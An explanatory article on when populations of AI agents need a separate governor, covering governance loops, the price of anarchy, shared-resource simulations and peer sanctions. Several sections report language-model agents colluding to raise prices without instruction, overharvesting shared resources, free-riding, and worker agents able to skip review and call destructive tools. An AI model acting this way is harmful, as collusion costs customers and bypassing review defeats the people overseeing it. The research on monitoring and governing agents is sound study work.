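# Centralised and decentralised governance of AI agent populations: when a separate governing entity is needed

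## What it means for a population of agents to have a governor

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step toward a goal, takes it with the tools it has and observes the result. An agent population is a set of such agents, with one owner or many, that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Two broad arrangements can keep a population's conduct within rules. The first is a governor, a human or software entity that sets or enforces the rules for the agents and is not one of them. The second is distributed governance, in which the agents make the rules themselves and hold each other to them. Economists and distributed-computing researchers have long asked whether a group can do without a governor, and language-model agents have made this a practical question.

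*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a building as a society of negotiating agents that act for occupants, owners and operators, whose interests partly conflict. Suppose each flat in an apartment block has an agent that buys heat from a shared plant, and electricity is cheapest at five in the morning. Each agent works out the best plan for its own flat, so they all order heat at five. The plant cannot meet the combined demand, and everyone wakes up cold, even though every agent worked correctly and stayed within its own flat's limits.

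Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat agents as interacting whenever one changes what another does or knows, including through a file that both can edit. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents, but assistants working for different employees of the same firm could already affect each other through shared calendars, documents and code.

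### Four functions

Governance consists of four functions: making rules, monitoring conduct, judging whether an act broke a rule, and penalising the breach. Either a governor or the agents can perform each function. In the apartment block, the functions might be divided as follows.

| Function | A separate governor holds it | The agents hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The management company caps the heat each flat may draw before seven | The tenants' agents vote on a cap |
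| Monitoring | The company's meters log every flat's draw | Each agent checks its neighbours' published readings |
| Judging | The company's software decides whether an excess was a breach or a faulty valve | A panel of other agents votes on the case |
| Sanctioning | The company adds a charge to the bill | The other agents refuse to swap heating slots with the offender |

Real arrangements can mix the columns. For example, the company might write the cap while the neighbours report breaches. Other cases are hard to place in either column. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists three traditional ways to organise enforcement: a single authority, a subset of agents equipped as police, or each agent enforcing the norms on itself. Police agents belong to distributed governance if they live under the rules they enforce, but they are effectively a governor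 if enforcement is their only job and the rules do not bind them.

Multi-agent research took the contrast between engineered and emergent order from social theory. In *Engineering Social Order*, Castelfranchi (2000) defined social order as any sufficiently stable structure that either reproduces itself through the agents' actions or comes from conscious orchestration by some of them. He complained that computer scientists relied too readily on rigid rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices. He expected decentralised social control to be one of the most effective approaches, but he wanted engineers to use all of them together.

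Twenty years later, Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, split the contrast into three: institutions can be emergent or designed, informal or formal, and decentralised or centralised. These properties tend to be correlated, but an institution's properties can change over time. In file-sharing, for example, users at first refuse to share with people who share nothing, which is an informal penalty that each user imposes alone. If the software later slows down service to non-contributors, the same rule becomes formal and designed. Reputation systems also fall between the categories, since they can run without a central authority but one can often improve them.

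### Who decides, and where the rules apply

Dafoe and colleagues describe a decentralised institution as one with no single trusted authority that can "make and enforce decisions" for the group. The phrase combines the power to make decisions with the power to enforce them, but an authority often has one without the other.

Suppose the owner of the block writes one heating cap and copies it into a controller in each of forty flats. Each controller checks and enforces the cap without contacting a central server. Authority over the cap is centralised, because the owner wrote the rule and can rewrite it, although an engineer might well call the system decentralised because enforcement is local. It is just as easy to build the reverse, in which the tenants' agents vote on a cap and a single server applies it.

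The older literature on norms has the same split. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) sorts enforcement schemes by whether the monitoring is done by the agents themselves, by one institutional entity, or by many distributed monitors that all apply a single institution's norms. Researchers proposed distributed monitors to get around the performance limits of a central one, and this left authority over the norms unchanged. Asking whether a system is centralised therefore means asking both where its rules run, which mainly determines how much traffic one machine must carry, and who can write them, which greatly affects the scope for abuse of power.

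### The governor as a loop

A governor has to respond to what the agents do, and the agents respond to the governor. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, proposed an early version of this loop that relies only on actions anyone can observe. Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote it out as a formal model. Their motivating case is a stock market in which trading algorithms pursue profit while a regulator wants stable prices. Each round runs like this:

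1. The environment gives each agent its own observation. It gives the governor the state of the whole system, the agents' observations, and a score for how well the system is meeting the governor's objective.
2. The governor computes a set of permitted actions for each agent.
3. Each agent picks one action from its set, by whatever method its owner built into it.
4. The environment carries out all the chosen actions together and moves to a new state. Before the next round, the governor and the agents can each revise how they choose.

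In symbols, the governor's policy $\pi_G$ takes the system state and an agent's observation and returns a non-empty subset $A_i$ of the full action set $A$. Two agents with the same observation in the same round therefore get the same permitted set, which makes the output closer to a general rule than to a personal order. The model also has a measure of how heavy the governor's hand is, the degree of restriction:

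$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{|A_i|}{|A|}$$

If an agent has ten possible actions and the governor forbids three, $\rho_i$ is 0.3. At 0 the governor permits everything and the population is effectively ungoverned. With one permitted action out of ten, $\rho_i$ is 0.9 and the agent has nothing left to decide, which is full control. Governing covers the range in between. (In this model the governor learns which actions to restrict by trial and error, but a person could fill the same place in the loop.)

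The governor needs a loop because of the adaptation in step 4. Oesterle and colleagues point out that agents capable of strategy can exploit any fixed set of rules. If the governor bans heating between five and six, the tenants' agents may all move their heating to a quarter to five, and the governor then has to check their behaviour again.

A governor also has to look at the agents jointly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that each stay within their permissions while their combined sequence of actions violates a constraint on the whole organisation. A monitor with access to only one agent's record cannot detect this. The same problem occurred in the cold apartment block, where each order for heat was acceptable on its own.

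A governor can restrict the agents' actions, or it can leave every action open and change what the agents gain from it, for instance by charging more for heat at five o'clock. The norms themselves can also change. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) sketches a supervision component that compares the agents' behaviour with the norms in force, checks whether the system is meeting its overall objectives, and revises the norms if it is not.

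Without a governor, each agent still observes, acts and adapts, but no component outside the agents keeps a score for the whole population. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which groups of language-model agents settled on shared names for things by interacting, without central coordination or a pre-programmed convention. This is evidence that order can emerge without a governor, but naming is an easy case. Every agent wants to match the others, so none gains by departing from a name once it has caught on. Dafoe and colleagues reserve the word *convention* for such situations and use *norm* where interests conflict and the pattern needs reward or punishment to hold it in place. Interests conflict in the heating problem, because a tenant's agent that ignores the cap gets a warm flat and leaves its neighbours worse off. Populations without a governor can therefore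 be very different from one another, since the agents may punish such behaviour themselves or there may be no governance at all.

### Preventing an action and punishing it

Rules can be imposed through regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or through enforcement, which leaves it possible but detects and sanctions it. *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the example of a train passenger who should pay before boarding. Anyone caught without a ticket faces a fine, and a guard should remove a passenger who refuses to pay it. Rail travel also has regimentation, in the form of ticket gates that stay shut for passengers without a ticket.

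Regimentation can't be used everywhere, because it requires a mechanism that blocks the forbidden action, and for many actions nobody can build one. *Governing Governance* adds the problem of exceptions, such as a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. A hard limit on the engine would stop that driver as well as reckless ones.

Enforcement has a different weakness, because it works only if the agent has something to lose. Oesterle and colleagues chose hard restrictions for this reason. A platform operator who cannot see inside other people's agents has no basis for assuming that a penalty will change their behaviour. Ghoroghi makes a similar argument for buildings, where a system can check an agent's commands before they reach the boiler and block those that don't comply. He acknowledges that such a checker relies on a model of the building, that sensors drift out of calibration,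 and that people will need recourse when it wrongly blocks a command.

Developers of language-model agents often only write the rule into the prompt, the text that instructs the model. This is neither regimentation nor enforcement. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) objects that nothing in the architecture of popular multi-agent frameworks then prevents a worker agent from skipping review and calling a destructive tool directly. Of the four functions, the developer has carried out rule-making but left out monitoring, judging and sanctioning.

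Some experimental evidence supports taking that omission seriously. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports on language-model agents playing firms in a simulated Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms can therefore profit by jointly limiting output. With 90 runs in each condition, a governance layer outside the agents cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A prohibition in the prompt alone, the easiest option to implement, produced no reliable improvement. These results come from one kind of simulated market, and a prompt may well do better where breaking the rule is less profitable.

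### Orchestration is a different job

Orchestration means dividing a task among agents and combining their work. It does not in itself limit what the agents may do, but many papers call it governance, so a search for "centralised governance" of AI agents returns a good deal of research on orchestration.

The clearest case is *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), where "centralized governance" means an instructor agent that chooses who speaks and in what order, summarises the discussion and decides when to end it. In one experiment, agents that each held a different part of a hospital record had to predict where the patient would go after discharge. The best instructor-led setup was right 58.8% of the time and used about 4,900 input tokens (the units in which language models process text). The best self-organised setup scored 59.8% and used about 15,100. A single agent with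 only the summary of the hospital stay scored 60.8%. These results are useful for judging how many tokens discussion takes, but they don't show whether a population needs a governor, because no agent had a rule to break or a reason to break one.

Other work uses the word in the same way. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) derives its "governance" architectures from historical political institutions and examines how they affect task completion, token use and the number of steps. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) calls one component a governor, which is meant to improve collaboration. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey, uses the more accurate term "centralized control" for a controller that assigns tasks and integrates the results.

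Other sources do separate orchestration from governance. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists orchestrating services and governing ecosystems of agents as separate parts of its programme. The trade publication Verdict distinguishes orchestration frameworks, which coordinate agents, from control planes, which sit above the agents and enforce policy on all of them. Product names can blur this distinction, since the IBM control plane in Verdict's article is called watsonx Orchestrate.

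One component can both instruct agents and govern them. For example, an instructor agent starts to govern when it also cuts off a participant for fabricating evidence. The important questions are whether the component has any power over an agent that misbehaves and whether anyone has measured the use of that power.

### Who owns the agents

The available governance arrangements depend on who deployed the agents. An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), assumed that a single organisation controls how all its agents are configured. Reid and colleagues drop that assumption and define three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents when they interact.

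Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. It can impose whatever rules it likes, and it trusts the agents because it knows where each one came from. The typical risks are emergent behaviour and errors that cascade from one agent to the next. In the apartment block, a landlord would run all the heating agents.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under a common framework, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party. Each organisation governs its own agents but cannot unilaterally control the others. For example, tenants might bring their own agents into a building and agree to its terms. The organisations have different incentives, and none can fully inspect another's agents.

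*Open environments* have no central authority. An agent that shops for electricity on the public internet meets counterparties that no one vouches for, so it has to treat them as untrusted by default and verify each interaction separately. A common baseline can still develop if participants voluntarily adopt shared standards. The literature calls this arrangement, which has several centres of authority, polycentric governance.

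Choosing a governor works differently in each tier. Someone who owns every agent can appoint one without anyone else's agreement, and only has to decide whether it is worthwhile. Members of a federation must first agree on one. In an open environment, no party has the authority to appoint a governor for everyone, even if one would be useful.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation moves from one tier to the next by its own decision to deploy there. That seems right for the agents it deploys, but less clearly so for agents that come from outside. They also note that consumers' personal agents are starting to use companies' customer-facing services, so a company can end up with a mixed population it never planned.

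## Estimating what is lost when nobody governs

A governor takes resources to build and run, so it helps to know how much a population would lose without one. The loss depends mostly on how the agents' interests relate to one another and to those of people outside the population.

In a *pure coordination problem*, the agents all want to do the same thing and don't much mind what it is. The heating agents in the apartment block need a common format for their orders, and any format will do once everyone uses it. In a *social dilemma*, a rule benefits everyone but each agent gains by breaking it, as with the cap on heat before seven. Agents can also cooperate in ways that benefit them but cause *harm to outsiders*. If the tenants' agents agree to run an old oil burner all night, every flat gets cheap heat but the smoke drifts to the people next door.

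One situation can contain more than one of these problems. For example, companies that sell similar products face a dilemma among themselves, because each can gain by undercutting the others. If they solve it by agreeing not to undercut each other, their customers suffer.

### The price of anarchy

Game theorists measure the loss with the *price of anarchy*. It compares the best outcome anyone could arrange with the worst equilibrium, meaning the worst situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. For costs, the definition is

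$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total cost in the worst equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total cost}}$$

For earnings the fraction goes the other way up, with the best possible total on top, so that 1 always means no loss.

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel between two towns. The wide road always takes one minute. The narrow road takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. No driver has a reason to avoid it, all 1,000 take it, and together they spend 1,000 minutes. A planner who sends only $x$ drivers down the narrow road gets a total of

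$$T(x) = x \cdot \frac{x}{1000} + (1000 - x)$$

The derivative is $x/500 - 1$, which is zero at $x = 500$. The total is then 250 minutes on the narrow road plus 500 on the wide one, or 750. The price of anarchy is 1000/750, or 4/3. The planner has made nobody worse off, because the drivers on the wide road still take a minute and the others now take half a minute.

*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that when drivers choose their own routes, the worst possible ratio of total delay to the minimum achievable is 4/3, provided that delay rises linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. The limit rises to 5/2 when each user is big enough to affect the delay. A planner can cut total delay by at most 25% in the first case and 60% in the second, but other problems have no such limit.

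### Thirty agents on one service

Suppose thirty agents share a service, such as a database, that slows down under heavy use. If they all keep to their quotas, each earns 10 per round. An agent that overdraws its quota earns an extra 2, but the resulting slowdown costs each of the thirty agents 0.2, including the one that overdraws. When $k$ agents overdraw, a complying agent earns $10 - 0.2k$, an overdrawing agent earns $12 - 0.2k$, and the group earns $300 - 4k$ in total.

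| Agents overdrawing | Each complying agent earns | Each overdrawing agent earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 300 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 296 |
| 15 | 7 | 9 | 240 |
| 29 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 184 |
| 30 | – | 6 | 180 |

An agent that overdraws gains 2 and bears 0.2 in damage, so it ends up 1.8 better off whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, therefore, all thirty overdraw and earn 6 each. The price of anarchy is 300/180, or about 1.67.

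The difference of 120 per round is often more useful than the ratio, because it is the most that governance could be worth. A governor that stopped all overdrawing would be worth having if running it took less than 120 per round, or 4 per agent. If it stopped only half the overdrawing, the limit would be 60. The ratio also depends on what other income is counted in the total. If every agent earned another 100 from unrelated work, the ratio would fall to 3,300/3,180, about 1.04, although the agents would still be losing the same 120.

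The loss also depends on group size. With five agents on the service, one overdraw would do total damage of 1 and bring in 2, so it would not be worth preventing. The damage equals the gain at ten agents. At thirty, one overdraw does damage of 6, while the agent responsible still nets 1.8.

This calculation covers a single round, but complying can be in an agent's interest when agents deal with each other repeatedly. It also assumes that the agents find the equilibrium. Language-model agents might cooperate more than they would at equilibrium, or might misjudge their own interests, so experiments are needed to measure the actual loss.

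### Coordination mostly takes care of itself

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested coordination with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent picked one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population.

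Whole populations nevertheless settled on one name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 agents settled at a similar speed. Measured by the agents' own scores, the only loss from having no governor came from mismatches before they agreed.

A collective bias also influenced which name won. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time, yet populations tended to settle on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. In tests on Llama 3.1, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that inspecting every agent in such a population could still miss the preference that ends up governing the group.

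Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the rival name. Depending on the model and the name, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn a settled convention, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any planted agents. These models are now old, and the thresholds for current ones may be quite different. But since agents can reach a convention by themselves, a governor's main use in coordination is probably to check which one has emerged and who pushed for it.

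### Shared resources are less safe

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is finished. The agents can talk as much as they like, but they have no way to make an agreement binding.

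Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in a fishing scenario and two similar ones. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs (its survival rate), while most models never did so. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined an established group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

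Some of this loss comes from poor reasoning rather than the lack of a governor. Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the collapses to models failing to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. A more capable model might avoid these errors without any change in governance.

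Newer models give partial support to that hope. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version of the fishery with eight models, including some from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4 families. An agent now needed 7 tons per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. Without any power to make laws, groups with plentiful fish reached the twelfth round with at least one survivor in 72.5% of runs, and got there with nobody starving in 52.5%. When the lake shrank until total supply only just matched what five agents needed, those figures fell to 20% and 5%. (The starvation rule means that none of these percentages are directly comparable with GovSim's.)

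The averages combine very different results from different models, though each model had only five runs per condition. With plentiful fish, GPT-5.4 Mini never overfished and kept all five agents alive in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its fishery lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished either, but ended with an average of only 1.6 agents alive. In the tighter lake, however, none of GPT-5.4 Mini's groups reached the end.

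Rehm also included a lake too small to feed five agents, where at least one agent starved in every ungoverned group. Most of that loss doesn't belong in the price of anarchy, because the groups started with no reserves and a governor could not have kept all five agents fishing and fed either. Ungoverned results should be compared with the best outcome available, which may itself be bad.

More reasoning does not necessarily help. *Cooperate or Collapse* suggests that foresight protects a commons, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where each player can keep its money or put it in a fund that benefits everyone. An agent that fully understands the thirty-agent example will know that it gains by overdrawing.

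### What happens when users copy success

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a case much like the thirty-agent service. Many assistants, each working for a different user, share an interface that slows down for everyone if too many of them use it heavily. The paper studies this problem through three standard games. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. For each game, each model produced 512 strategies from prompts that favoured the group and 512 from selfish prompts.

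Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who played in groups of 4 or 64. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. The table gives the population's welfare after 2,000 generations, where 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: pay into a fund that everyone shares | 65% | 4% |
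| Collective risk: enough agents must pay to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool: harvest a regrowing resource gently or heavily | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. The payoffs of the public goods game help explain why. Each unit a user contributes is doubled and split equally among the group, so the contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn well and attract imitators.

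Good instructions did not always lead to high welfare. When Willis and colleagues ran the common pool game with 64 of Gemini's group-minded strategies and no selfish ones, welfare reached only about 50%.

These conditions make cooperation difficult. The agents could not communicate or recognise one another, they had only two actions, and users cared only about earnings. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not as a prediction of what will happen in real deployments. The results are most relevant to open environments where many anonymous agents meet. The situation of five agents that belong to one company and can talk to each other is much closer to GovSim.

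### When the agents prosper and customers pay

Pricing is the best-studied case of harm to outsiders. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it with low prices of their own for a while, then gradually raised them again.

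Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that two language model agents reached high prices much faster than algorithms that need a long training period in the market. The prompts asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. Changing a few harmless-looking lines of the prompt affected how high the prices went.

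Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. They rewound a session, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, so at least one large improvement in capability has not removed the problem.

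*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market in which four sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit. If each seller only responds to the others' current prices, they end up charging 1.33 and earning 0.08 each per period. Their joint profit is highest when they all charge 2.05, which earns each of them 0.20. But if one seller drops its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its own profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

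The sellers therefore face a social dilemma among themselves. If only their profits are counted, competition has a price of anarchy of about 2.5, and price-fixing would look like a successful cure. However, the ratio depends on whose gains and losses are included. Based on Lee's demand figures and the standard formula for consumer surplus, moving from the competitive price to the joint monopoly price costs customers about 0.66 per period, while the four sellers together gain 0.48.

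Lee ran this market with inexpensive models from four providers and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stop buying. Of the markets that mixed models, only the one with an agent from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

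High prices are not inevitable, though. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared ways of deploying the same kind of agent. Agents that set one price every period and saw the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that only occasionally chose a spread of prices, using a summary of their own past profits, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut for a quick profit.

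Similar behaviour appears outside pricing. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) reports that agents competing for shared resources coordinated in collusion-like ways without being instructed to collude, and that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent this.

### Can the sellers be their own regulators?

There is a simple argument that sellers' agents can't keep prices competitive by governing themselves. Under distributed governance, the agents would have to write the rule against high prices, report breaches and impose the penalties, even though they profit from high prices. In Lee's market, a seller that voted for competitive pricing would cut its own profit from 0.20 to 0.08. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms already penalised each other for charging less. Better tools for self-governance might well make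 high prices more stable in such a population.

None of these pricing experiments let the sellers vote on binding rules, so the argument relies on incentives. But those incentives are strong, and the obvious objections are weaker than they seem.

Collusion may collapse without intervention because the sellers do not benefit equally. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents that pulled prices up earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below them. But a collapse would not necessarily lower prices. The GPT markets never settled, and their customers faced prices above the monopoly level.

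Owners could also choose agents that compete, and Bichler and colleagues show that such deployments exist. But the owners are sellers, who earn more when prices stay high. Telling the agents not to collude is a poor substitute, because only the outside governor reliably reduced collusion in *Institutional AI*.

A better objection is that outsiders can become members. If customers' agents join the population and get a say over its rules, not every member will gain from high prices. This could work, but customers would need enough votes to block the sellers, and they would need to know they were paying too much. Baronchelli gives a reason to doubt that they would know. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a marketplace in which agents traded goods on behalf of 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. People with the weaker model got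 worse deals but did not notice, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as everyone else did.

The argument therefore holds where every member profits and the people harmed have no say. But not every separate governor would help. If the sellers hired a firm to set all their prices, it would be separate from the agents it governed, yet it would make the collusion more efficient. Customers need a governor that answers to them, or enough power within the population to protect themselves.

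## Checking whether the agents can enforce rules on one another

Agents without a governor can enforce a rule on each other in two ways. They can stop cooperating with an agent that breaks the rule, so that it loses future earnings, or they can spend their own resources to penalise the offender immediately. Both work under conditions that a designer can estimate before deployment.

### When the fear of losing cooperation is enough

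In the earlier example of thirty agents on a shared service, an agent that overdraws its quota gains 1.8 in that round. If the agents all agree to keep to their quotas until they detect a breach, and to overdraw permanently after that, a detected breach would reduce everyone's earnings from 10 to 6 per round. The offender would therefore lose 4 in every later round.

The size of that loss depends on how long the agents expect to keep dealing with each other. Let $D$ be the chance that another round follows the current one, and $q$ the chance that the others detect a breach. The expected number of later rounds is

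$$D + D^2 + D^3 + \dots = \frac{D}{1-D}$$

so complying is in an agent's interest if

$$1.8 \le 4q\,\frac{D}{1-D}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad D \ge \frac{1.8}{1.8+4q}$$

If detection is certain, $D$ only has to reach 0.31. If the others notice one breach in twenty, it has to reach 0.9, which means that an agent must expect nine more rounds on average. The threat is credible because overdrawing is each agent's best response once everyone else overdraws. (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, derive a condition of the same form for agents that threaten to leave a leader who exploits them.)

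This punishment harms twenty-nine innocent agents along with the guilty one, so false alarms do a lot of damage. If the agents wrongly accuse each complying member with a probability of 0.1% per round, a group of thirty will make a false accusation about once every 34 rounds, and the first one will end its cooperation. The agents can limit the damage by returning to their quotas after a fixed number of rounds of punishment. With $q$ at 0.05 and $D$ at 0.99, ten rounds of overdrawing are enough to deter a breach.

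Shutting out only the offender would be better still, because the offender would lose its whole income of 10 per round. $D$ would then need to reach only 0.78 when $q$ is 0.05. But the agents must know who broke the rule and have some control over access to the service. The players in the games that Willis and colleagues simulated had neither this knowledge nor this control. They saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could respond to a breach only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone.

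The threat of exclusion also fails if a banned agent can return under a new name. The agent earns 10 again in the next round and loses nothing by its breach, so no value of $D$ is high enough to deter it. A joining fee restores some of the threat. If a detected offender must pay a fee $F$ to rejoin in the next round, the condition becomes $1.8 \le qDF$. With $q$ at 0.05 and $D$ at 0.9, the fee must be at least 40, or four rounds of honest income, and every honest newcomer has to pay it too.

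### When partners change every round

In a large population, two agents may deal with each other only once. The victim of a breach then cannot withhold cooperation from the offender later, so any penalty has to come from agents that were not involved.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that members of a group can enforce cooperation on one another even if each knows only what happened in its own encounters. The punishment spreads by contagion. A member that has been cheated starts to cheat everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and eventually nobody cooperates with the original offender.

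Contagion is slow at first. If thirty agents meet in random pairs, the number of cheaters can at most double each round, from 2 after the first breach to 4, 8 and 16, so the offender has at least a few rounds to exploit partners that don't know it has cheated. Victims also have a reason to keep cooperating, because doing so would delay a collapse that hurts them too. Kandori's result therefore requires suitable payoffs as well as patience. Mistakes spread just as deliberate breaches do, so contagion seems a poor choice for software agents that make errors.

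Kandori found a much less destructive alternative, in which every member carries a label that its partner can see. A member that commits a breach gets a bad label for some time, and its partners treat it badly until the label recovers. Only the offender is punished, and a mistake does limited damage. But someone has to update the labels truthfully, and an offender has a strong incentive not to.

### A judge with no power to punish

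Medieval merchants had a solution to the labelling problem. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled the private judges who settled disputes at the Champagne fairs, where merchants from distant towns traded with people they might never meet again. The model calls such a judge the *law merchant*, and a round of trade works as follows:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
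2. The two merchants trade, and either of them can cheat.
3. A victim can take the case to the judge at a further cost, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the judge finds that one merchant cheated, he orders that merchant to pay damages. He cannot force him to pay.
5. If the offender refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks.

Merchants do not deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so refusing to pay means losing future trade. If honest trade earns a merchant 4 per round and $D$ is 0.9, that future trade is worth 36, so he will pay any damages below 36. The damages must also exceed his gain from cheating and be large enough to make bringing a case worthwhile for the victim.

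The restriction in step 3 exists to keep the system funded. Without it, merchants would be tempted to save the fee and rely on others to check for cheats. If few merchants made enquiries, an offender would lose little by leaving a judgment unpaid.

Of the four functions of governance, the law merchant handles judging and record-keeping, while the merchants do the sanctioning. This puts him between a governor and distributed governance. A similar registry for AI agents might suit open environments, where no party has the authority to penalise everyone. It would not need access to the agents' code or money. Whoever ran it would have to be honest, however, since a judge who can ruin a merchant with a false report can also demand a bribe to withhold it. The registry would also have the same problem with names, because an offender who returns under a new name has no unpaid judgments on record.

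### Who pays to punish?

A *peer sanction* is a penalty that one agent imposes on another at a loss to itself. It takes effect immediately, so it can deter an agent that does not expect to stay in the population for long.

Punishment is hard to sustain because it is itself a contribution to the common good. Suppose an agent on the shared service can give up 0.6 to take 1.8 away from an offender, which cancels the gain from one breach. Each breach takes only 0.2 from the punisher, so it has to prevent three more to recover what it gave up. The twenty-eight other agents get the same benefit without giving up anything. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, and if they all do, nobody punishes. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*, named for agents that keep the rule but don't help to enforce it, as distinct from first-order free-riders, which break it.

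People punish one another even when it costs them money. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but the group as a whole 0.6 better off. In one condition, members then saw each other's contributions and could pay to assign punishment points, each of which cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%.

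Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it had contributed. If each of the other three spends 1 token on one punishment point, the free-rider's earnings fall to 30.8, less than it would have earned by contributing. If only two of them punish, it keeps 35.2 and is still better off than if it had contributed. A selfish player wouldn't punish, at least in the last round, when punishing can't influence anyone's later behaviour.

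The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups every round.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Stayed the same | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of members contributed everything in the final round when punishment was possible. Without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Members also directed their punishment at low contributors. Those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of their earnings for that round.

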